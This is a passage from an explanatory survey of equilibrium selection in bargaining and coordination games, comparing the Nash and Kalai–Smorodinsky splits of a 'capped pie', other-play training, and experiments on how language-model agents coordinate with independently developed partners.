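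*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test in the game of Chicken. Two drivers each swerve or go straight. They get 3 each if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. The paper's agent, DUOS, uses a learned rule to update its policy after every match. The program applies the rule under both ways of naming the two actions and averages the results, so the names cannot affect what the agent learns.

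DUOS had the tournament's best self-play score in Chicken. But it did not give way against two rivals that went straight, and most of those rounds ended in a crash. Making an agent indifferent to names does not settle which driver should accept the lower payoff. These agents kept learning over 50 matches, so the result is not directly comparable with cross-play between fixed policies.

The same tournament shows why a bargaining test should report payoffs rather than wins. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS had the highest average payoff even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

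### An experiment on the capped pie

No published experiment appears to combine other-play with different fairness rules in a game where those rules disagree. Such an experiment on the capped pie would take little compute. If demands come in thirds of a unit, player 1 has only 301 possible demands and player 2 has 151, and the players can still choose either rule's split.

One developer would train agents on the product x₁x₂, which is highest at the Nash split. The other would train them on the smaller of x₁/100 and x₂/50, which is highest at the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. Each would use its own code to train eight pairs of agents by self-play and eight by other-play. Two more groups would train on the total payoff, one in the capped pie and one in the uncapped. The uncapped pie is a control, because swapping the players is a symmetry there and other-play should help.

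The table gives the predicted cross-play totals, averaged over both seatings. The predictions assume that every run reaches the best score for its training method and objective, and that self-play runs trained to maximize the total are spread evenly over the efficient splits.

| Game and objectives | Self-play training | Other-play training |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped pie, both train on the total | 33.3 | 100 |
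| Capped pie, both train on the total | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Capped pie, both train on the Nash objective | 100 | 100 |
| Capped pie, both train on the Kalai–Smorodinsky objective | 100 | 100 |
| Capped pie, one developer trains on each fairness objective | 41.7 | 41.7 |

The two results of 41.7 under self-play have different causes. When both developers train on the total, agents from different seeds of the same program clash, whereas when they train on different fairness rules, only agents with different objectives do. Reporting the two seatings separately would also distinguish the two cases, because the fairness rules should give exactly 0 in one seating and 83.3 in the other, while runs trained on the total should average about 41.7 in both.

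If every run reaches the maximum of its fairness objective, the prediction for mixed pairs follows from arithmetic, but training may not reach that maximum. A Nash run could stop at (60, 40), where the product is 2,400 instead of 2,500, because neither agent can raise the product by changing only its own demand. Developers could restart training and keep the runs that score highest on their own objective. They should also report cross-play from before this selection, because discarding runs removes some of the disagreement the test is meant to measure.

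A mixed score well above 41.7 would need careful checking before anyone credited other-play with resolving the disagreement. If self-play totals also fell, the agents would probably have become cautious, as they do under heavy entropy regularisation.

A mixed score of 100 could come from a mistake in the list of symmetries, because wrongly including a plain swap of the players leads every agent to demand 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky developer could detect the mistake from its own objective, which would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. Recording player 2's payoffs in half-units would also expose the mistake, because the developers' splits depend on the units only when training includes the false swap.

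## Language-model agents and shared written principles

A language model can bargain without learning from payoffs over thousands of episodes. It acts on a description of the game, so the names of the actions, their order and even the language of the description can affect its choice. Other-play assumes that developers share no names, but language models share most of their vocabulary and sometimes draw the same conclusion from a name. Instead of agreeing on a training rule, developers can also put the same written principle into every agent's instructions.

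Hayler, Chirra and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied both possibilities in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), using nine small games in which two players share every reward. They tested two kinds of agents. A text agent receives the game's description, its role and the history so far, then names its next action. A code agent reads the description once and writes a program that can play either role. Each program corresponds to one training run, so pairing programs gives a cross-play score. The researchers instructed all the agents to try to coordinate well with independently developed partners.

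### Cat and Dog

The study's main example is the pet game that Hu and colleagues used to explain off-belief learning. Alice can signal the animal with a light, remove the wall so that Bob sees it, for a safe total of 5, or quit for 1. Bob's guess gains or loses 10, and here he can also quit, for 0.5. If Bob acts on the light, and m is the probability that he reads it as Alice intended, signalling is worth

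10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10,

which is more than 5 only if m is above ¾. For two strangers with no agreed code, m is ½.

Many text agents signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better, then picked "cat" as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite meaning the "natural convention" and never considered quitting.

Hayler and colleagues also prompted each model 100 times from the same position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it almost every time.

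Signalling would make sense for a model that knew its partner was a copy of itself, provided it always used the same code. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. But it had no consistent code, and it turned the light on for both animals. Bob's best response to such a signal is to quit for 0.5.

The paper's appendix reports how often newer models removed the wall at three levels of reasoning effort.

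| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped these models, especially Claude Opus 5, but it hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because its longer reasoning more often relied on a shared convention that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 overall, yet it chose the safe option far less often, so developers can't count on more capable models to solve the problem.

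### Wording as a cue

Rewording the Cat and Dog game changed how the models played, although the payoffs stayed the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were red and blue lights instead of a light turned on or off. Qwen3-14B quit more often when the game was described in German.

Code agents relied heavily on the order of words. Many programs put the cat before the dog and "on" before "off", so the light meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so darkness meant a cat. In German the order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze* in the alphabet. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog for three of the five models that wrote programs, and for all five together.

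| Model that wrote the program | Self-play | With programs from the same model | With programs from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| All five models | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Each model's score in the third column comes from only three pairs of programs. Even so, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen almost perfect coordination and missed the losses against other models. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky developers would make the same mistake in the capped pie, but the mismatch there comes from a difference of principle rather than, as here, an arbitrary code.

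Agents that rely on shared wording can also outscore methods that ignore names. In a small card game with two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe option worth 8, methods that ignore names choose the safe option. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched A to 1 and C to 2. But agents can fail to coordinate when a cue in the wording conflicts with a cue in the payoffs. In another game, one lever had a payoff of 1.01 and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

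Economists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point, a term from Schelling. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that people had also answered. The models often coordinated as well as people did, but they relied more than people on the order of the options and on central positions, and they did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. Adding an instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' performance to human level or above.

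### The coordination-friendly definition

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of this kind, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It plays the part that a shared training rule plays in other-play. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid arbitrary conventions and gives it two checks:

1. Does the plan use a signalling convention that "could be replaced by a different, equivalent convention"?
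2. If the players are symmetric, does the plan assign them roles that could be swapped?

If the answer to either question is yes, the agent should choose something else. In Cat and Dog, the answer to the first question is yes for both meanings of the light, so the agent should remove the wall.

In one test, four models from different developers played Cat and Dog in all 16 combinations of roles, with five games each. They averaged 3.3 without help and 4.3 after reading examples of good coordination in three other games. With the definition, every combination scored exactly 5.

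When each model was paired with itself, the definition lowered the rate of coordination failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The table shows three of the games. Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog with levers in place of animals. In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long.

| Game | Model | Score without definition | Score with definition | Failures without | Failures with |
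|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

Ad-Hoc Conventions counts as an improvement because failures disappeared, but average scores fell by about half for Grok and 40% for GPT-5.2. Partners in this game can work out a code in the first rounds and then earn 10 a round, but agents with the definition took the safe 5 in every round and never formed a code. In Brittle Bridge, agents with the definition sometimes waited for each other to go first.

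Hayler and colleagues consider this excessive caution less harmful than relying on a code that the partner doesn't share. That is reasonable for Cat and Dog, where a misread signal carries a penalty of 10. In a long negotiation, where partners can learn from early rounds, the gains lost to caution could matter more.

The definition helped code agents much less. It raised their average score with other models' programs in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46, but it did not close the gap between self-play and cross-play outside that game and the one with the red arrow.

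The researchers also had a program search for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote policies for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. A language-model critic then revised the policies to comply with each proposed text. The search favored texts that led to high cross-play scores in both games. The winning text, about a third as long as the handwritten version, tells agents to prefer actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations" of what both players can see. It also warns against actions that work only if the partner guesses a particular unstated reason. When Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, it did better with this text than with the handwritten one, and programs from different models improved modestly.

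### Both definitions in the capped pie

All nine games in the Oxford study have a shared reward. We can see how the definitions would apply to bargainers by using the capped pie, where the Nash rule gives (50, 50) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (66.7, 33.3).

The handwritten definition works much like other-play put into words. In the uncapped pie, it allows a 50–50 split but rules out 60–40, because the players are symmetric and could swap roles. In the capped pie, the players are not symmetric, so the second check does not apply. The first check rules out only conventions that have an equivalent replacement. No relabeling turns the Nash split into the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, so both pass. Two developers could therefore follow the definition faithfully, and their agents could still average 41.7 when they bargain with each other.

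This assumes that "equivalent" means "the same apart from labels", which the definition does not state. A model might take it to mean "equally good". Both splits use all 100 units, so under that reading both would fail the check, as would every other efficient split, and the agent would have to demand something else. Agents with identical instructions could therefore disagree because they read one word differently.

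The machine-discovered definition is more useful here because it focuses on what the partner might be thinking. Suppose each agent thinks its partner could plausibly follow either rule. The table shows what each demand would earn.

| Demand | If the partner follows Nash | If the partner follows Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Player 1 demands 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 |
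| Player 2 demands 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Player 2 demands 50 | 50 | 0 |

Only the first and third demands succeed under both readings, so the agents would demand 50 and 33.3. Expected return symmetries can favor the same cautious pair.

Whether a cautious demand is better depends on how common each rule is. Let q be the probability that the partner follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Player 1 expects 66.7q from the larger demand, so the cautious demand of 50 is better if q is below ¾. Player 2 expects 50(1 − q) from the larger demand, so the cautious demand of 33.3 is better if q is above ⅓. Both players therefore gain from caution when q is between ⅓ and ¾, but outside that range one of them would do better with the larger demand. The definition refers to plausible readings but doesn't specify how to weigh them.

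It also leaves open which readings are plausible. The family of rules that connects the two solutions causes no difficulty, because all its splits lie between those of the two solutions and the cautious demands are compatible with every one. But if player 2 also allows for a partner that demands 75, its safe demand falls to 25. An agent that treats more readings as plausible would therefore claim less and get the worse deal.

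### Games with conflicting interests

Experiments with language models in Bach or Stravinsky (Battle of the Sexes in many papers) give mixed results. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one-shot games without communication. Each copy had the information that its partner was the same model, and the researchers rotated the names of the actions. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 matches the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike.

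Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes and two other types, and the small model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps when both players should do the same thing, but can backfire when one has to give way. For example, if each copy reasons that it should go to its own favorite concert, the two will not meet.

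Agents from different developers face a harder test. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In one version of Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs are (10, 7) if both players choose the first option and (7, 10) if both choose the second. A transposed version swaps these payoffs, and random letters replace the option names. A model that chose by position would pick its own favorite in one version and its partner's in the other, so comparing the two distinguishes a preference for an outcome from a habit of picking the first option.

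Across six coordination games, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. But the average includes easier games with no conflict over which option to choose, as well as Matching Pennies, where one player wants to avoid a match. Most games also lasted ten rounds with a visible history, so players could take turns. However, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in cross-play among four models, every pairing that included the smallest one broke this turn-taking.

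Prompt wording also affects how agents play these games. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared Arabic, English and Vietnamese prompts and found that total rewards in Battle of the Sexes varied substantially with the language and the model. Letting the agents talk did not reliably help, and GPT-4o coordinated less well when it could communicate. Prompts that ask a model to consider its partner seem more promising. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Akata and colleagues found that a "social" chain-of-thought prompt, which has a model predict its partner's move before choosing its own, significantly improved coordination.

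A visible cue can help players coordinate even when their interests conflict. In a game that Aharon and colleagues call the Bargaining Table, two players assign each disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if not, both lose a fifth of it. One obvious rule is to give each disk to the nearest player. Paired with recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points, about the same as a program that follows this rule. Instructing the model to be greedy lowered its average to 27.3.

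### Demand games

Affonso also had models play the demand game with 100 tokens and no cap. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. In cross-play among 16 mostly inexpensive models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Two agents that each demand 41 tokens reach a deal but leave 18 unclaimed, so at these levels agents would usually lose tokens by demanding too little rather than too much. The stronger models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition.

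Averages can hide failures in single rounds. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes a five-round game over a dollar in which one model demanded 45 cents, its partner demanded 75, and neither got anything.

Some experiments avoid such failures by changing the rules. In a splitting game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), when the players' claims add up to more than the total, they receive shares in proportion to their claims, so each player does best by claiming as much as possible. If the capped pie used this rule, with claims limited to 100 and 50, the players would receive 66.7 and 33.3. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, so a rule meant only to prevent breakdowns would also determine which standard of fairness the outcome follows.

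Language models also come to negotiations with habits of fairness. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that when two agents negotiated over shared resources, they requested equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes, because the agents' projects had different needs and an unequal division would have produced a better joint result.

The form of the question can change which standard a model applies. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored efficiency when they proposed an allocation, but equitable outcomes when they chose the fairest one from a list. Two developers could therefore build agents from the same model that pursue different ideas of fairness.

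In the capped pie, agents could clash just because their developers described the game differently. A model that defaults to equal numbers would make the Nash demand if the description counts units of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky demand if it records player 2's payoff in half-units.

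## What could settle the choice between fair rules

Other-play cannot choose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits of the capped pie, so the developers need another basis for the choice. A shared tie-breaking function would be enough in principle, because it would lead every run trained on the total payoff to the same split. But ranking the splits means choosing a standard of fairness, so developers who disagree about the split will disagree about the function too. A function that favors equal amounts selects (50, 50), and one that favors equal fractions of each side's best payoff selects (66.7, 33.3).

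### Choosing a rule as a game

Suppose one company's agent always sits in seat 1 and another's always sits in seat 2, as a seller and a buyer would. Each company chooses the rule its agent follows.

| | Player 2 follows Nash | Player 2 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows Nash | (50, 50) | (50, 33.3) |
| Player 1 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0, 0) | (66.7, 33.3) |

The game has two equilibria in which neither company randomises, and in both the companies choose the same rule. If both follow Nash, player 1 would lose 50 by switching alone and player 2 would lose 16.7. If both follow Kalai–Smorodinsky, the losses from switching alone would be 16.7 for player 1 and 33.3 for player 2. The companies prefer different equilibria, because player 1 gets 16.7 more under Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 gets 16.7 more under Nash.

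This is a form of Chicken in which the cautious demands, 50 for player 1 and 33.3 for player 2, correspond to swerving. There is also an equilibrium in which both companies randomise, but it gives each of them, on average, only as much as its cautious demand.

The conflict disappears if each company's agent is equally likely to take either role. Each company then averages 50 when both use the same rule, whichever rule it is, and both earn less when their rules differ. Two trading firms that both buy and sell could therefore accept almost any tie-breaking function, unless they care about fairness for its own sake, but a permanent seller and a permanent buyer could not.

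### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten proposed a theory that selects a single equilibrium in every game. Van Damme explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) that they required the selection to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, so a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. Other-play starts from a similar requirement. Harsanyi and Selten go further and use two criteria to compare equilibria that no symmetry connects.

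Payoff dominance favors an equilibrium that is better for every player. It cannot help here, since each company prefers a different one.

Risk dominance asks which of two equilibria is safer when the players know that one of them is the solution but not which. In the capped pie, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Player 1 does better demanding 50 than 66.7 if it thinks the chance that player 2 follows Nash is above ¼. Player 2 does better demanding 50 than 33.3 if it thinks the chance that player 1 follows Nash is above ⅔.
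2. Neither player knows what chance the other has in mind, so each treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to demand 50 with probability ¾, and player 1 expects player 2 to demand 50 with probability ⅓.
3. Given these expectations, player 1 would average 44.4 by demanding 66.7, so it demands 50. Player 2 would average 37.5 by demanding 50, more than the safe 33.3, so it also demands 50.

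Both players end up at the Nash split. In games where the first replies do not form an equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten's procedure gradually adjusts the players' plans and expectations until the replies do.

With two players and two choices each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses that the players would suffer by switching alone. The products are 50 × 16.7 = 833 for Nash and 16.7 × 33.3 = 556 for Kalai–Smorodinsky, so Nash is risk dominant.

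The same calculation works for any two efficient splits in the demand game. Let the splits be (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), with y₁ larger than x₁ and disagreement worth zero. The products of the losses are x₁(x₂ − y₂) for the first split and (y₁ − x₁)y₂ for the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives

x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Risk dominance therefore favors the split with the larger product of payoffs, and the Nash solution wins against every other split.

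According to van Damme, wanting a solution with this property was an important guide for Harsanyi and Selten in developing their theory. In unanimity games, where players get nothing unless they all choose the same outcome, the theory selects the outcome with the largest product of payoffs, provided no other outcome ties with it.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not always agree with the Nash solution. Suppose two players divide a dollar and player 1 has an outside option worth α dollars. The theory gives player 1 the larger of √α and ½, so if α is 0.36, player 1 gets 60 cents. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both give player 1 more, 68 cents, if the 36 cents were treated as its disagreement payoff.

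### Reasons to reject these criteria

A developer who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can object that the two-by-two game leaves out the most important information, which is that player 1 could get as much as 100. The rule depends on this maximum. Leaving it out comes close to assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up. This developer would therefore see risk dominance as another way of choosing the Nash rule rather than a neutral way to decide between the two rules.

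Some arguments for risk dominance do not start from the Nash product. Van Damme describes work with Carlsson in which players observe payoffs with slight errors. In two-player games with two choices each, even a very small error can lead both players to the risk-dominant equilibrium, because each worries about what the other has seen and what the other thinks it has seen. In some models of learning, players also settle on this equilibrium in the long run if they occasionally experiment.

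Small changes to a bargaining game can change which rule it favors. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Anbarci and Boyd, 2008) studies two variations of the demand game. In one, the equilibrium outcome is the Nash solution. In the other, the possible outcomes depend on a fixed probability that bargaining breaks down, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is the most robust. Developers who want to rely on such models to choose a rule would first have to agree on which one describes their negotiation.

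Harsanyi and Selten's two criteria can also conflict. In one version of the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both take a risky action and 2 each if both take a safe one. If they choose differently, the risky player gets nothing and the safe player gets 3. Payoff dominance selects the risky action, while risk dominance selects the safe one. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but van Damme finds their reasons not fully convincing, and in 1995 Harsanyi proposed dropping payoff dominance. If two developers followed different versions of the theory, their agents would choose different actions in this game.

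A developer may also think that more than the mathematical structure should count. If buyers and sellers in some trade have always split such gains evenly, that custom is a good reason to expect an even split, but Harsanyi and Selten's theory excludes it by design.

### Letting the rules bargain

The developers could instead agree on a procedure that takes both rules as inputs. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) analyzes one in which each player names a bargaining solution and claims the payoff that solution gives it. If the claims are incompatible, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a player more than it claimed, and the players apply their solutions again to the remaining outcomes.

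In the capped pie, player 1 first claims 66.7 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 claims 50 under Nash. Player 1's best possible payoff is now 66.7 instead of 100, so its rule divides the pie in the ratio 66.7 to 50 and its claim falls to 57.1. The next two rounds lower its claim to 53.3 and then 51.6, while player 2 keeps claiming 50. The claims approach (50, 50), so player 1 gains nothing by choosing the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

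The choice of procedure matters, though. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* compares van Damme's procedure with one by Chun. Under each procedure, only one bargaining solution is an equilibrium choice in every game, and the paper points out undesirable properties of both. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) shows that van Damme's procedure can produce inefficient outcomes and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusions. A developer who favors the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and could work out that van Damme's procedure leads to the Nash rule would have no more reason to accept the procedure than to accept the Nash rule itself.

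### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their definition, a norm includes the behavior it expects, a test for deviations and a punishment. Their agent is a version of the tit-for-tat agent from their other experiments, but it has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It starts with one function from the set and then makes two checks as it plays:

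1. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its own set.
2. If the partner seems to be defecting, the agent punishes it.

Checking in this order keeps the agent from punishing a partner that merely has a different idea of fairness.

If agents played the capped pie repeatedly, a seat 2 agent that accepts both rules would recognise a demand of 66.7 as the Kalai–Smorodinsky demand and might switch to that rule. It would treat a demand of 90 as defection, since neither rule allows it.

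If both agents accept both rules, they can each pick one at random and pick again after every mismatch. Their picks match half the time, so they average one mismatch before they settle, with an average loss of 58.3 units. Agents committed to different rules lose that much on average in every round.

Stastny and colleagues found that coordination in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky failed only when the two agents' sets of welfare functions did not overlap. The table shows how flexibility helped in the worst pairing of the bargaining Coin Game.

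| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff only | Inequity-averse function only | 0.12 |
| Total payoff only | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Inequity-averse function only | 0.91 |
| Either | Either | 0.91 |

Sets that don't overlap do not always lead to failure, since two inflexible agents did well in this game when they exchanged roles.

### The price of flexibility

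A flexible agent that accepts either welfare function is easy to exploit, because it ends up following the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Stastny and colleagues study this in a working draft, using a protocol in which each agent announces the set of welfare functions it accepts. The protocol picks one at random from those they have in common. If there are none, each agent plays a default policy.

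The table applies the protocol to the capped pie, where agents with no rule in common each follow their own.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts Nash only | Player 2 accepts Kalai–Smorodinsky only | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash only | (50, 50) | (50, 33.3) | (50, 50) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky only | (0, 0) | (66.7, 33.3) | (66.7, 33.3) |
| Either | (50, 50) | (66.7, 33.3) | (58.3, 41.7) |

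Two flexible agents share all 100 units, but this is not an equilibrium. Either company could gain 8.3 by accepting only its favorite rule, but if both did so, they would get nothing. The companies are therefore still playing Chicken, now over who will be flexible. In a pure coordination game, where the players do not care which option they choose, accepting every option is never worse than accepting fewer.

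An agent that picks again after each mismatch has a similar incentive to favor the rule it prefers. If player 1 picks Kalai–Smorodinsky, its favorite, 80% of the time and player 2 picks evenly, they still agree half the time, but 80% of their agreements are on Kalai–Smorodinsky. If both pick their own favorite 80% of the time, their expected loss before they settle rises from 58.3 to about 202 units.

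Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental. If a rule's split is an equilibrium, an agent facing a partner committed to that rule can never earn more than the rule gives it. An agent that reaches efficient outcomes with every kind of partner must therefore accept whatever its partner insists on. A developer can limit the agent's losses by carefully choosing the set of rules it accepts. A player 2 that accepts only these two rules may end up with 33.3, but a stubborn partner can't push it down to an agreement at 10.

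### Tossing a coin between the rules

Conley and Chakravorti (2004), in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, consider players who prefer different bargaining solutions and choose between them at random. Averaging two efficient outcomes usually gives an inefficient one, because the average of two points on a curved boundary lies inside it. They prove that averaging the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always gives an efficient outcome in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

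In the capped pie, a fair coin toss between the two splits loses no total payoff. Both splits lie on the line where the payoffs add up to 100, and so does their average, (58.3, 41.7). In the tariff game with a risk-averse candidate, the payoff boundary is curved, but the two solutions are so close together that a coin toss lowers the candidate's payoff by less than 0.1% compared with a fixed tariff that is equally good for the Union.

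The agents must see the same coin toss. If each tosses its own coin, all four combinations of rules are equally likely, and the average payoffs fall to (41.7, 29.2). The coin could be a public random number drawn after both companies have deployed their agents, so that neither can influence it. As in Bach or Stravinsky, the companies must also agree on which result stands for which rule. With a fair coin, neither company prefers one assignment to the other, so a tie-breaking function could choose one without favoring anyone.

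The companies might still disagree about the odds. If the coin selects Kalai–Smorodinsky with probability r, player 1 averages 50 + 16.7r and player 2 averages 50 − 16.7r, so player 1 wants a high r and player 2 wants a low one. Stastny and colleagues note in their working draft that choosing the lottery is another bargaining problem. Even odds are an obvious compromise, but the symmetries of the capped pie do not require them.

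### What the parties must tell each other

Once the developers have agreed on a rule, their agents still need to know the payoffs it applies to. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) describes a protocol for repeated games in which each player's payoffs are private. The agents communicate their payoffs through a code of actions in the first few rounds, then play an efficient equilibrium they have agreed on for those payoffs. If an agent's partner doesn't follow the protocol, the agent switches to a safe learning rule. The code is arbitrary, so an outsider who doesn't know it cannot expect to cooperate with these agents.

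The protocol does not ensure that the agents tell the truth, and different rules reward different lies. In the capped pie, suppose player 2 pretends that it can use all 100 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then gives it 50 instead of 33.3, while the Nash rule gives it 50 either way. In the tariff game, the risk-averse candidate can pretend to be risk-neutral and get a tariff of 0.5 under either rule. It gains more from this lie under the Nash rule, because an honest report would get it a lower tariff there than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Developers who expect a particular kind of lie could reasonably choose the rule that rewards it least.

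### Using other-play with an agreed rule

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that developers can solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium by agreeing on a welfare function in advance, even without knowing the environment their agents will face. They add that several policies may still maximise the same welfare function, and in their experiments they use an entropy bonus to select one. Other-play can help with this selection when the remaining policies differ only in arbitrary labels.

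For example, suppose the 100 units of the capped pie are stored in two identical warehouses, 50 in each, and the companies have agreed on the Nash rule. Each player could take one whole warehouse, for payoffs of (50, 50), but if both claim the same warehouse, the deal fails. The players could also split each warehouse evenly, but the extra transport would reduce each payoff by 2, to (48, 48).

Self-play agents trained on the Nash product learn to take one whole warehouse each. In some runs player 1 takes the left warehouse, and in others the right. Agents from the same run earn 100 in total, but agents from different runs average 50 if the two conventions are equally common. Other-play treats swapping the warehouses as a symmetry, so taking whole warehouses has an average product of 1,250, while taking half of each has a product of 48 × 48 = 2,304. Other-play agents therefore take half of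 each and earn 96 in total with any partner trained the same way.

Other-play would not be enough without the agreed rule. Agents trained on the total payoff would stop depending on left and right, but agents from separate runs could still learn different ways to divide the contents of each warehouse. Those agents would clash when paired, as they do in the ordinary capped pie.

The agreed rule also makes tie-breaking easier. If the rule selects a single pair of payoffs, several policies that reach that pair may still tie under other-play, but each company gets the same payoff from all of them. The companies can then share even an arbitrary tie-breaking function without either losing by it.
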